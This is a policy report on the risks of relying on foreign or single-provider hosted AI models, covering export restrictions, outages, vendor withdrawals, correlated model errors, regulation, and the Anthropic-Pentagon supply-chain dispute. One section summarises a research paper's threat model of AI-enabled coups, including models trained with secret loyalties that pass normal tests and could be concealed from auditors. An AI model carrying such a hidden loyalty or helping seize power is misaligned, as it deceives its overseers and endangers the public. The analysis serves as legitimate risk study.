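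Christakis accepts that the dependence is real and that one government could remove a capability from the whole world at short notice, but he disputes the claim that Washington did so to harm its allies. He is probably right about the motive. Still, his explanation is less comforting for foreign users than it sounds, because it means American law makes them easier to cut off than Americans.

He also wrote before the government eased the order on 26 June. The order did not discriminate against allies at first, but for a few days after it was eased, the American organisations on the government's approved list could use Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems, and comparable organisations in allied countries could not.

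The short duration of the restrictions is better evidence for his view. All foreign users had access to Fable 5 again on 1 July, and a government trying to coerce others would have asked for something in return. But the Commerce Secretary kept the right to reimpose the restrictions, so careful foreign governments still have to plan for another order.

### What GPS and encryption suggest

Satellite navigation shows how allies respond to a power that nobody has used against them. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, Russia restored GLONASS, and China set up BeiDou, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the possibility of denial was enough to prompt this spending, since no assurance between states is ever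 fully credible. On this evidence, governments will look for alternatives to American models even if they accept everything Christakis says about June.

GPS is a poorer guide to whether efforts to build national AI models will succeed. Once in orbit, Galileo's satellites provided much the same service as GPS for years, whereas a national AI model that matched the frontier on release would fall behind within months unless its owner kept spending. Satellite receivers are a more useful comparison. An ordinary phone can use several satellite systems and keep working if one fails. A hospital that can switch between two models from different countries has similar protection, and this costs far less than creating a new frontier developer.

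In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, so American companies sold weaker versions abroad. Exported web browsers often used 40-bit keys, while the American versions used 128-bit keys, which were vastly harder to guess. Abdillahi fears something similar for AI, with a full model for Americans and a limited one for everyone else. A host could do this quite easily by turning off cybersecurity functions for foreign accounts.

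The government largely dismantled the encryption controls by 2000. People had published the methods and shared the software, European countries had jointly opposed the controls, and American companies wanted the sales. The EU won easier access for its members first, which is one of Abdillahi's reasons for wanting African states to bargain together.

This history applies more to open-weight models than to hosted ones. Anyone with a copy of an encryption program could run it on a normal computer, and a good program stayed useful for many years. Users of a hosted model never receive the weights, and a copy of an older model loses value as better ones appear. Controls on hosted models may therefore last longer than the encryption controls did. Even if the controls eventually failed, a country that spent a year without the best defensive tools could suffer serious harm.

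### What would protect a dependent country?

Each remedy protects against a different risk. The costs below are mostly rough estimates from Woodward and Rogoyski. Sovereign inference means running a model on infrastructure under the legal and physical control of the country that uses it.

| Remedy | What it protects | Rough cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty or contract guarantees | Notice, reasons and some form of redress | Little money, but possibly political concessions | A company must obey a lawful order, and a government may break its promise in an emergency |
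| Sovereign inference on licensed weights | Private prompts, and continued service if the copy needs no permission from abroad | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | The developer may refuse or keep a remote lock |
| Open-weight reserve | Continued service and private prompts | A similar sum for a national system | The model is older, and its successors may not be open |
| Pooled regional model | Local languages and a stronger negotiating position | Shared between members | Agreement is slow, and the member with the servers gains leverage over the others |
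| National frontier training | Control of the newest capabilities | Billions of dollars, rising each year | Nearly every country lacks the money, staff and chips |

Contracts cost little but cannot do much alone. After the tariff disputes of 2025, Microsoft promised to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its cloud services in Europe. This promise is useful because a large company is better placed to sue than its customers are. But a lawsuit takes time, and a customer could be without the service for weeks even if Microsoft eventually won. The one American challenge to the June order never reached a ruling.

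A treaty would bind the government that gives the orders. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest published criteria, advance consultation, exceptions for allies and a remedy for mistakes. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* notes that some countries are already seeking legal assurances of access to foreign models. An exception for hospitals, power companies and national cyber agencies seems the easiest part to achieve, since the US could keep restricting everyone else. Washington showed with the Mythos 5 list that it can define such a group at short notice.

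Keeping an open-weight model in reserve is the most dependable protection against a cut-off, provided the country stores the weights itself and owns enough machines to run them. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3. At the earlier price of about $256,000 for eight Nvidia H200s, 64 would cost roughly $2 million, excluding servers, power and staff. This system could not serve a whole government, but it would keep a few essential tasks going. Staff would have to practise switching models, because a different model may fail on prompts and tools built for Claude.

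The US government gives its own agencies similar advice. NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of June 2026, tells the national-security agencies to use commercial or open-source models from diverse suppliers and to keep operational control of their systems.

### Who holds the lock on a licensed copy?

Sovereign inference on licensed weights seems the best of these remedies because it would let the country run a frontier model at home. The developer would deliver the weights to a local data centre under a contract, and a local operator would handle the requests and keep any logs. This protects prompts from a foreign host very well. How much it helps in a cut-off depends on whether the copy can keep running without the developer.

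If the copy needs a new digital permission from the developer every week, an American order could stop it within a week. If it needs no permission, it will keep running despite the order, but the developer cannot recall it when somebody discovers a dangerous flaw. The remote lock that allows a safety recall also gives the developer's government leverage. The two governments could agree that a shutdown needs approval from both, which would protect the customer from a sudden order but delay a shutdown in a real emergency. Both sides might more easily accept a lock that disables only cybersecurity functions.

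Each extra site also gives thieves another target. RAND, an American research institute, defined five security levels for model weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The first should stop amateurs, the second professional hackers looking for easy targets, the third criminal syndicates and insiders, the fourth the usual operations of leading intelligence services, and the fifth those services' highest-priority operations. RAND advised developers to keep all copies on a limited number of closely monitored systems, and licensing weights around the world works against that advice.

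A single theft of the weights is enough to put the model permanently outside the developer's control. If each site had a 1 per cent chance of theft in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one theft would be 1 per cent with one site, about 10 per cent with ten and about 39 per cent with fifty. These numbers are only illustrative. Real sites differ, so a thief would choose the weakest, and a flaw in software that all the sites share could expose them together.

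Confidential computing can reduce the danger of theft by keeping the weights encrypted so that the local operator can't read them. A developer could also license only models that open-weight models have nearly matched, so that a stolen copy would add little, but customers would then be paying for something only slightly better than a free download. The models that customers most want to license are also the most attractive to thieves, so developers will probably offer them only to a few countries with very secure data centres, leaving poorer countries to rely on open weights.

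### National AI with American parts

Much of what vendors sell as sovereign AI leaves the buyer dependent on the United States. Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) examines the Trump administration's programme for exporting American AI. Buyers decide how to configure the systems and set the rules for their use, but the chips, frontier models and cloud infrastructure remain American or under American control.

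In CNAS's index, more than three-fifths of the projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve a US company. Nvidia supplies chips for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 per cent between April and August 2026. This may show growing independence, but some projects may not name their suppliers.

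Abu Dhabi's Sovereign AI Cloud has a budget of $3.54 billion and more than 4,000 Nvidia chips. It keeps government data inside the emirate, but an American company, Oracle, supplies and operates it. The arrangement gives Abu Dhabi better control over where its data is stored and more computing power than most countries have. It gives much less protection from an American order, because Oracle has to obey US law. A buyer who wants that protection should ask whether its own staff could keep the system running if such an order forced the supplier to leave immediately.

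Brookings (2026) argues that no country can separate itself entirely from the global research, supply chains and data that AI relies on. The sensible aim is to remove the dependencies that can cause sudden harm. A country can tolerate relying on imported chips more easily than relying on a foreign company that can lock it out of its hospital software overnight.

### Training a model at home

Only the last remedy in the table would give a country its own frontier capability, and it is far more expensive than the others. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion, and the cost of a frontier model's final training run has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020. At that rate, a competitive run that cost $1 billion one year would cost $3.5 billion the next and about $12 billion the year after. Growth may be slowing as electricity and money run short, but the country would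 still have to catch up before it could benefit.

The EU has the best chance outside the two leaders, because it can pool many states' resources. It hopes to raise €200 billion for AI and build four or five large facilities with about 100,000 chips each. A single American site, Colossus 2, has about 550,000. The EU would still import the chips, and European industry pays about twice the American price for electricity.

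Reaching last year's standard costs much less than reaching today's, because better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. After two years, a country needs only about an eighth as much. As part of a South Korean national effort, a group led by SK Telecom trained a model with 519 billion parameters on at most 1,536 Nvidia chips in about 73 days and published the weights. The model has less than a fifth as many parameters as Kimi K3.

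A weaker model can still be the right choice when control matters more than capability. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a model Switzerland trained from scratch, to translate confidential documents. CNAS reports that the adapted model was better at this than Meta's Llama Scout. Such a model would be much less useful for finding unknown flaws in a power company's software, where the latest hosted models have their clearest advantage.

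CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that for countries behind the frontier, adopting AI quickly can matter more than sovereignty. This is a good argument against spending billions on a national competitor to Claude, but a country can adopt AI quickly and still keep a modest backup. For example, a health ministry can use the best American model every day and keep an open-weight model ready on its own machines.

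## What are the risks of depending on one provider?

Domestic customers also have reason to keep a second model ready, because a hosted model can become unavailable without any government order. The host's machines can break down. The host can also change its prices or terms, stop serving a particular customer, or retire or alter the model. Damage can also occur while the service is working normally, because if thousands of institutions use the same model, they all make its mistakes.

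### When the machines fail

Late on 9 June 2025, California time, a routine operating-system update cut many of OpenAI's servers off from the network. OpenAI reported that error rates peaked at about 35 per cent for ChatGPT and 25 per cent for the API. The worst hours, 2 a.m. to 8 a.m. in California, covered most of the European working day. IsDown's *Outage in OpenAI* (2025), which copies OpenAI's status messages, reports that the API had fully recovered by 7:34 p.m. and nearly all of ChatGPT by 10:32 p.m. These times appear to be in UTC, so the outage would have lasted about 13 hours for API customers and 16 hours for ChatGPT users.

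A 25 per cent failure rate is an inconvenience for a person who can ask again, but a much bigger problem for an agent that needs 20 successful calls in a row. If failures were independent and the software never retried, the agent would finish 0.3 per cent of its tasks. With one retry per call it would finish about 28 per cent, but the retries would add traffic to a service already short of capacity.

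Two weeks later, a wrong routing rule made most requests to one of OpenAI's main API services fail for 13 minutes, according to OpenAI's *Increased errors in the API* (2025). Most customers can wait out an outage that short, but a hospital or a payments company needs a fallback in case one lasts 13 hours.

Both failures began in ordinary computing equipment, not in the model, which seems to be typical. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that infrastructure was the main cause of the incidents it examined at Microsoft. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorted 156 serious incidents into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, and operations. Engineers have long dealt with most of these problems, so customers can ask a model company the same reliability questions they already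 ask a cloud company.

### When the terms or the model change

Anthropic changed its terms in June 2026 with a data-retention rule that overrode zero-retention agreements. Providers can also change usage limits. Digital Trends' *Stung by OpenAI pulling GPT models from Cursor?* (2026) reports that Anthropic replaced a temporary 50 per cent increase in Claude Code's weekly limits with a permanent 25 per cent increase on 14 September. Customers still had more than the original limit, but a team that had planned its work around the temporary one lost a sixth of its allowance.

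Language model prices have mostly fallen. The OECD's June 2026 policy brief, *Artificial Intelligence markets*, estimates that prices, adjusted for quality, fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026. A customer's bill can still rise, because agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots do. If the price per token falls by 80 per cent and a company uses ten times as many tokens, its bill doubles.

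A host can also change the model itself, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023. A customer may not notice, even if it keeps testing the model. Suppose an insurer tests a model on 2,000 old claims and finds 40 errors. After an update, it finds 40 errors again, but on different claims. The error rate is the same, but staff who had learned which claims to double-check are now checking the wrong ones.

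Hosts also retire models, and both of those versions of GPT-3.5 have since been retired. Retirement is easier to notice than a silent change but harder to avoid. Unlike an outage, it is permanent unless the host brings the model back, so the customer has to test a replacement on the host's timetable. Some hosts let customers choose a fixed version, which prevents silent changes but only postpones retirement. A customer with its own copy of an open-weight model avoids both problems.

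### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is a popular tool for writing software. Its customers could choose between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, and this neutrality was part of its appeal. In June 2026 SpaceX, which by then owned Elon Musk's AI company xAI, agreed to buy Cursor's maker for $60 billion in shares. The purchase closed in August.

On 28 August, after SpaceX acquired Cursor, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that the contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI proposed 12 November as the end date, the longest notice the contract provided, and said it would not supply future models in the meantime. It said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, because Twitter had broken a contract after Musk bought the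 company and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service.

This concern may have been sincere, but OpenAI was also refusing to supply a competitor. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) notes that Cursor and SpaceX's AI business had released their own model, Grok 4.5, in July. A customer can therefore lose its supplier if it is bought by someone the supplier distrusts or competes with, even if it hasn't changed how it uses the model.

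Cursor was better placed than most to cope with losing access to OpenAI's models. Its co-founder Michael Truell, quoted in The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI's models* (2026), said that they served about 5 per cent of its user traffic and that Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure". Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor, so a rival supplier was ready to take the traffic. A tool that sent 80 per cent of its requests to OpenAI would have had much less time to find an alternative and a much weaker position in negotiations.

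The programmers who used Cursor faced more work than the 5 per cent figure suggests. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) reports that they could connect their own OpenAI accounts and pay OpenAI separately, but only for chat and agent requests, not for autocompletion, background agents or automations. They could also install OpenAI's programming extension or choose another company's model.

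In the end OpenAI did not cut them off. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that OpenAI extended access on 12 November without setting a new deadline, and SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November. On 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement. According to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), the agreement keeps OpenAI's models in the product, adds the GPT-6 family, including Astra, and strengthens protections around how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs.

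OpenAI hasn't explained why it changed its mind, and neither company has published the protections or the price. Clubic repeats guesses from the news site TechCrunch, including that OpenAI wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public. Cursor's customers spent three months not knowing whether to rebuild their workflows, and those who moved early went through a switch they turned out not to need.

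### How concentrated is the market?

The OECD brief calls the market for language models "highly oligopolistic", meaning that a few firms dominate it, but also finds that those firms compete hard. It says market-share data are difficult to obtain. The available figures measure different things, and none shows each model company's share of customers.

| Measure | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
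| Developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding | 9 in January 2024, 47 in April 2026 | Companies with a model on offer, however few customers they have |
| Developers on the OECD's "economic frontier" | From 2 to 8 in about three years | Companies offering the best quality available at some price |
| Changes of leader on Epoch AI's capability index | 17 from February 2024 to June 2026 | Changes in who has the highest score, even by a small margin |
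| Three largest cloud companies | 74% of the global cloud market in 2023 | All cloud computing, not only AI |
| Nvidia | 90% of the market for graphics processors in 2023 | The type of chip that runs most AI models |

The cloud and chip figures are old for such a fast-moving industry, and the OECD takes them from other researchers, but they still indicate where concentration is greatest. A customer can choose among several strong models, but many of them will run on the same kind of chip in data centres owned by a handful of companies. In *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*, an assessment for a European think tank, Küsters and Kullas (2026) also consider computing power the most significant bottleneck, though they note a dramatic increase in the use of open-source models.

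The leading AI developers do compete with each other. The lead changed seventeen times in 28 months, or about once every seven weeks. The OECD also finds that a model stays on its economic frontier for only a few months. Customers benefit even if they never switch, because their own supplier has to keep improving its models and cutting its prices.

The lead can change often even when there are few suppliers, because it can pass among the same companies. New competitors need enormous sums for chips and data centres. The OECD cites a forecast that the five largest American technology firms will spend $660 billion on capital investment in 2026, up from $400 billion in 2025.

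Rapid change can even discourage customers from switching. Suppose moving to a better model would cost a company $200,000 in rewriting prompts, repeating tests and retraining staff, and the better model would save it $20,000 a month. If the new model stayed ahead for a year, the company would save $240,000 and recover the cost. If its current supplier caught up after three months, the company would save only $60,000 and lose $140,000 overall. A company that expects its supplier to catch up that quickly is better off staying, even though a better product is nearly always available elsewhere.

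Switching costs will probably grow as businesses give agents access to more of their systems. Moving a website chatbot to another provider may require only a new address for its requests and some retesting, but moving an agent that can read a company's files, approve refunds and change its software also requires new permissions and security checks. The OECD expects such security concerns to raise switching costs and to favour large companies that can sell a model, a cloud service and security products together.

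### The same mistake everywhere

Even when the service is reliable, customers who depend on one model share its errors. If 1,000 hospitals use separate models that each misread a certain kind of scan 1 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, about ten hospitals will misread any given scan. If they all use one model with the same error rate, usually none of them will misread it, but occasionally all 1,000 will. The average number of errors is the same, but an error made by every hospital is harder to notice because none of them has a different answer to compare it with.

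The shared model in this example is no worse on average, but a shared algorithm can also lower the average quality of decisions, even if it is more accurate than what it replaces. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. They imagined two firms that hire in random order, each choosing one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluators or buy a ranking from a vendor. The vendor's algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking.

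An example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. Three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. Human evaluators rank the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time, and the algorithm 60 per cent. Errors follow the Mallows model, a standard model in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. The table gives the average value of the candidate a firm hires.

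| | Other firm uses its own evaluators | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluators | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both buy it and each gets 6.18. Each would have got 6.21 if both had kept their own evaluators. The loss comes from the second hire. The firm that hires second would bring a fresh opinion about the remaining candidates if the firms ranked them separately, but with a shared ranking it takes the next name on a list that may already contain a mistake.

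The loss in this example is only about half a per cent. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) studied a more general version of the model. (This is Robert Kleinberg, whereas Jon Kleinberg wrote the 2021 paper.) They proved that when each firm chooses its own source of advice, the total value of the people hired is always at least half of the best achievable total. They describe this as reassuring, but it is only mildly so, because half the value could still be lost. The proof assumes, roughly, that each source is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one, and without that assumption the loss has no limit.

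Neither result applies directly to every use of AI. When one firm hires a person, other firms can't, but a correct diagnosis at one hospital doesn't stop another hospital from making the same one. Where decisions don't compete in this way, switching everyone to a more accurate model raises average quality, and the remaining danger is that the errors all happen together.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

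Using several models would help most if their errors were independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether errors were independent across more than 350 models. They used existing answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

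On the smaller leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had guessed randomly among the three wrong answers. On the larger one, the figures were 42 per cent and about 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. A customer who picks the two best models may therefore get less variety than one who picks two mediocre ones.

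These figures somewhat overstate the problem. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, so even people answering independently would agree on them more often than by chance. A mistake in the answer key would have the same effect. Multiple-choice questions are also a limited guide to how models behave in longer tasks.

The same researchers had 20 models score 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions, then simulated a market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had picked interviewees at random, only about 0.3 per cent would have got none. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job, so not all of the rejections were unfair.

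Another part of the simulation was more favourable to shared models. When each firm could hire only one person and applicants could choose between offers, hired applicants ended up with employers they liked better if all the firms used the same model. Firms did best when they used the latest models from different companies, even though those models made similar errors, because accuracy benefited them more than variety.

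Forecasting offers a second test. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events and found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell together perfectly. If every pair among *N* forecasters has the same correlation *r*, the group is equivalent to about *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*) independent forecasters. By this formula, the three models together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

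Part of that correlation reflects surprising events rather than shared defects, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens. Some models may also have seen the outcomes in their training data, which could distort the figure.

Extra copies of one model add very little independent judgment. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) put ten agents running on the same model into a betting market and found them equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market did no better than a single agent. A fund manager could easily miss this problem when agents use different methods. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes an investment system with 21 such agents and warns that a shared model could turn their apparent variety into "a single hidden bet". Because these agents build portfolios with conventional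 calculations, the risk lies mainly in the stage where they judge one another's work.

Software engineers found the same thing before language models existed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. It also cites a recent study of twelve models on 224 programming problems, in which combining five models by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. A second model is still worth having, but a customer who assumes the models' errors are independent will expect too much from it.

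### How much does a backup help?

The same reasoning applies to outages. If two providers are each down 0.5 per cent of the time, for unrelated reasons, both will be down together 0.5 per cent of 0.5 per cent of the time, or about 13 minutes a year. A shared cause that takes down every provider 0.1 per cent of the time would add almost nine hours a year to that.

| Providers the customer can use | Hours a year with no model |
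|---|---|
| One | 52.5 |
| Two | 9.0 |
| Three | 8.8 |

Adding a second provider removes more than four-fifths of the downtime. A third removes only about 13 minutes more, because nearly all the remaining downtime comes from the shared cause. To reduce downtime further, the customer needs a backup that the shared cause does not affect.

The most obvious reason two providers might fail together is that they depend on the same cloud company. Both may rent machines in the same data centre, or a customer may reach both models through one cloud account. Both could also be affected by a faulty update to software they share, or by a jailbreak that works on both models and forces them to switch off the same function. The government order of June 2026 named only Anthropic, but one that restricted a type of capability could stop Claude and GPT on the same evening.

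One provider's outage can also overload another. If customers of a failed service all switch to the same backup provider within a few minutes, that provider may receive several times its normal traffic. Engineers call this a thundering herd. A customer that has reserved capacity with its second provider is much safer than one that only has an account there.

A small open-weight model on the customer's own machines avoids most of these shared causes. It may also make different mistakes from the main model, but the customer should test this, because companies train their models on similar data and sometimes on answers from each other's models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that counting providers or model families can overstate how much variety a system has. A hospital could run both models on 500 past cases with known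 answers and count how many both models get wrong.

### Do the rules for critical suppliers cover model companies?

Banks have depended on a few technology companies for years, so financial regulators already have rules for this problem. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers and to plan how they would leave any supplier that supports an important function. Contracts for such functions must include a transition period in which the supplier keeps providing the service while the firm moves elsewhere.

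DORA defines technology services broadly enough that a hosted model very probably counts. A bank that used Claude or GPT for an important function would need a contract with a transition period, which would give it more protection than Cursor's users had. But the rule binds financial firms, and a small bank may struggle to get such terms from a large model company.

European regulators can also supervise suppliers directly. Once they designate a technology company as critical to the financial system, they can demand information from it, inspect it and issue recommendations. Their first list, from November 2025, named 19 companies, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no specialist model developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Under that list, if a bank bought Claude through Amazon, regulators directly supervised its cloud supplier but not the model's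 developer. This leaves a gap, because a cloud company can keep its machines running and still be unable to offer a model that the developer has withdrawn.

Before regulators designate a supplier as critical, they consider how easily banks could replace it. How long a bank would need to move its own work to another model is a better test of this than how many alternatives exist. Model companies could argue that substitutes are plentiful because the leading model changes often. But if several large banks used the same model to detect fraud and each needed six months to replace it, the supplier would be critical even if eight other companies offered equally good models.

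The UK Treasury can designate a supplier whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The supplier must then report serious incidents to the financial regulators and test its ability to keep services running. A model company could qualify, but it has no duties under these rules until the Treasury designates it.

Both systems could make outages rarer and shorter, and the EU's transition periods would help a bank whose supplier decided to leave. Neither system would stop a host from retiring a model or allow the host to ignore an American order. They also cover only finance, although a hospital or a power company may depend on a model just as heavily.

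### Making it easier to leave

The EU's broader rules on switching cloud suppliers, summarised by The Next Web, have since September 2025 let customers leave on two months' notice and move their data within 30 days. From January 2027, the old supplier may not charge for the move. Nobody has yet ruled on whether access to a model through an API counts as a cloud service under these rules. The rules also do not protect customers when the supplier is the one that wants to leave, as happened to Cursor's users, whose only notice came from a contract between two other companies.

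Even a clear right to switch providers would not make models interchangeable. A customer can export its prompts but may have to rewrite them for another model. A customer that has fine-tuned a hosted model can take its training examples elsewhere but not the resulting weights, so it has to pay for the fine-tuning again. Customers can reduce the work and expense of switching by keeping their prompts, test cases and records of past errors in their own systems from the start.

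An untested backup may also fail when the customer needs it, because a password has expired, a permission is missing, or the second model can't use the company's software tools. Sending perhaps 5 per cent of ordinary requests to the backup every day would reveal most of these problems early and show staff how the second model's answers differ.

Agents are harder to move to another provider in the middle of a task. If an agent's model fails after it has issued half of a batch of refunds, the replacement needs a list of the customers who have already received their money. *FailureAtlas* (2026), which classifies failures in services that use several model providers, cites a benchmark for such handovers. Until handovers are reliable, a company should keep its own record of every completed step so that another model or a person can continue from there.

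Contracts can cover much of the remaining risk. A customer can ask for a fixed model version, notice before its retirement and a period of continued service if the supplier ends the agreement. It can also try to limit the supplier's rights after a takeover, since the takeover clause allowed OpenAI to give notice to Cursor. The notice period should be longer than the customer's last practice switch took. The 11 weeks that Cursor had would be too short for a company that needs five months to move. A business that reaches a model through another company's product should ask how much notice that company would get, because its own access cannot outlast that company's.

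## Who gains power when a few companies and governments control access?

The company that hosts one of the strongest models, or a government that can give that company orders, decides who may use the model and for what. Customers have no say in this, even if they have a tested backup and can survive the loss of a supplier. The controls that let Anthropic ban spies and scammers would also let a host favour its friends, shut out its critics or keep its best model for itself. In 2026 Anthropic and the US government went to court over who sets the limits on use when the customer is the military.

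### Three routes to a coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, examines how a small group could use AI to take over a state, even an established democracy. Its argument is a forecast about systems that outperform human experts, not today's models. It identifies three routes, and only the first depends heavily on central hosting.

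The first is exclusive access. Executives, or the officials who oversee them, could keep for themselves a model far better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design, strategy or persuasion. Hosting makes this easy because the company holds the weights and its leaders choose who gets the full version. In the extreme case, the model is used only inside the company.

The second route is a secret loyalty. A developer could train a model to serve one person while still passing every normal test. A government might then install it in drones or ministries. The loyalty is in the weights, so an open-weight model could have it too. Outsiders can examine an open-weight model for as long as they like, but they may still miss a well-hidden loyalty. With a hosted model, the company could also show auditors a version without the loyalty and run a different one.

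The third route is replacing people who could refuse orders. Coups need soldiers, police and civil servants to cooperate. The August 1991 coup in Moscow failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. A leader whose weapons and offices run on obedient AI has fewer people to persuade. This route does not need central hosting, because a government could run an open-weight model on its own machines and train away its refusals. An independent supplier might even hinder it by forbidding such uses, as Anthropic tried to do.

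### The terms Anthropic refused

The fullest public account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on 27 August. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used special versions called Claude Gov. Its security agency cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the department signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

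Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a new platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract it signs.

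Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. He wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. On surveillance, he argued that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that no vendor would hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) describes as normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the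 limits. The threats were contradictory, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that the department could not do without it.

### The designation

Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, allowing six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, his statement would have barred a firm that sold boots to the army from using Claude for its accounts, and Amazon, a military contractor, from supplying Anthropic with computing power. Within days the Treasury, the State Department and other agencies with no part in the dispute were dropping Claude.

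The formal designation of 3 March was based on a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. Lin found that Anthropic had no way to do so. Once it handed the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it could not see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. Its two limits were only contract terms, and it could not check whether the military obeyed them. The day after the designation, Michael was still emailing Amodei draft contract language and writing "I think we are very close here".

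Anthropic therefore did not host Claude Gov in any practical sense. Its power came from deciding how to train the model and on what terms to supply it, and a developer keeps that power even after it gives up the ability to shut the model down.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The California court soon suspended the sanctions it was reviewing. The federal appeals court in Washington refused to do the same. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military technology during a war.

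The two courts also reached opposite final rulings. Two law-firm notes, Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* and Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), explain how the second court distinguished its case from the first.

| | California district court, 27 August | Washington appeals court, 25 September |
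|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Hostile motive | Necessary, and absent here | Unnecessary |
| Anthropic's control over Claude Gov | None after delivery | Training before delivery was enough |
| Reason for the sanctions | Punishment for public criticism | Refusal of a contract term |
| Lack of advance notice and a hearing | Unconstitutional | A harmless error |
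| Result | Anthropic won a permanent injunction | The designation stands |

The appeals court split two to one. *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, an Associated Press report on myMotherLode, quotes the majority as having "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions". The majority read the law as applying to what the company did, regardless of its reasons. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law also required malice.

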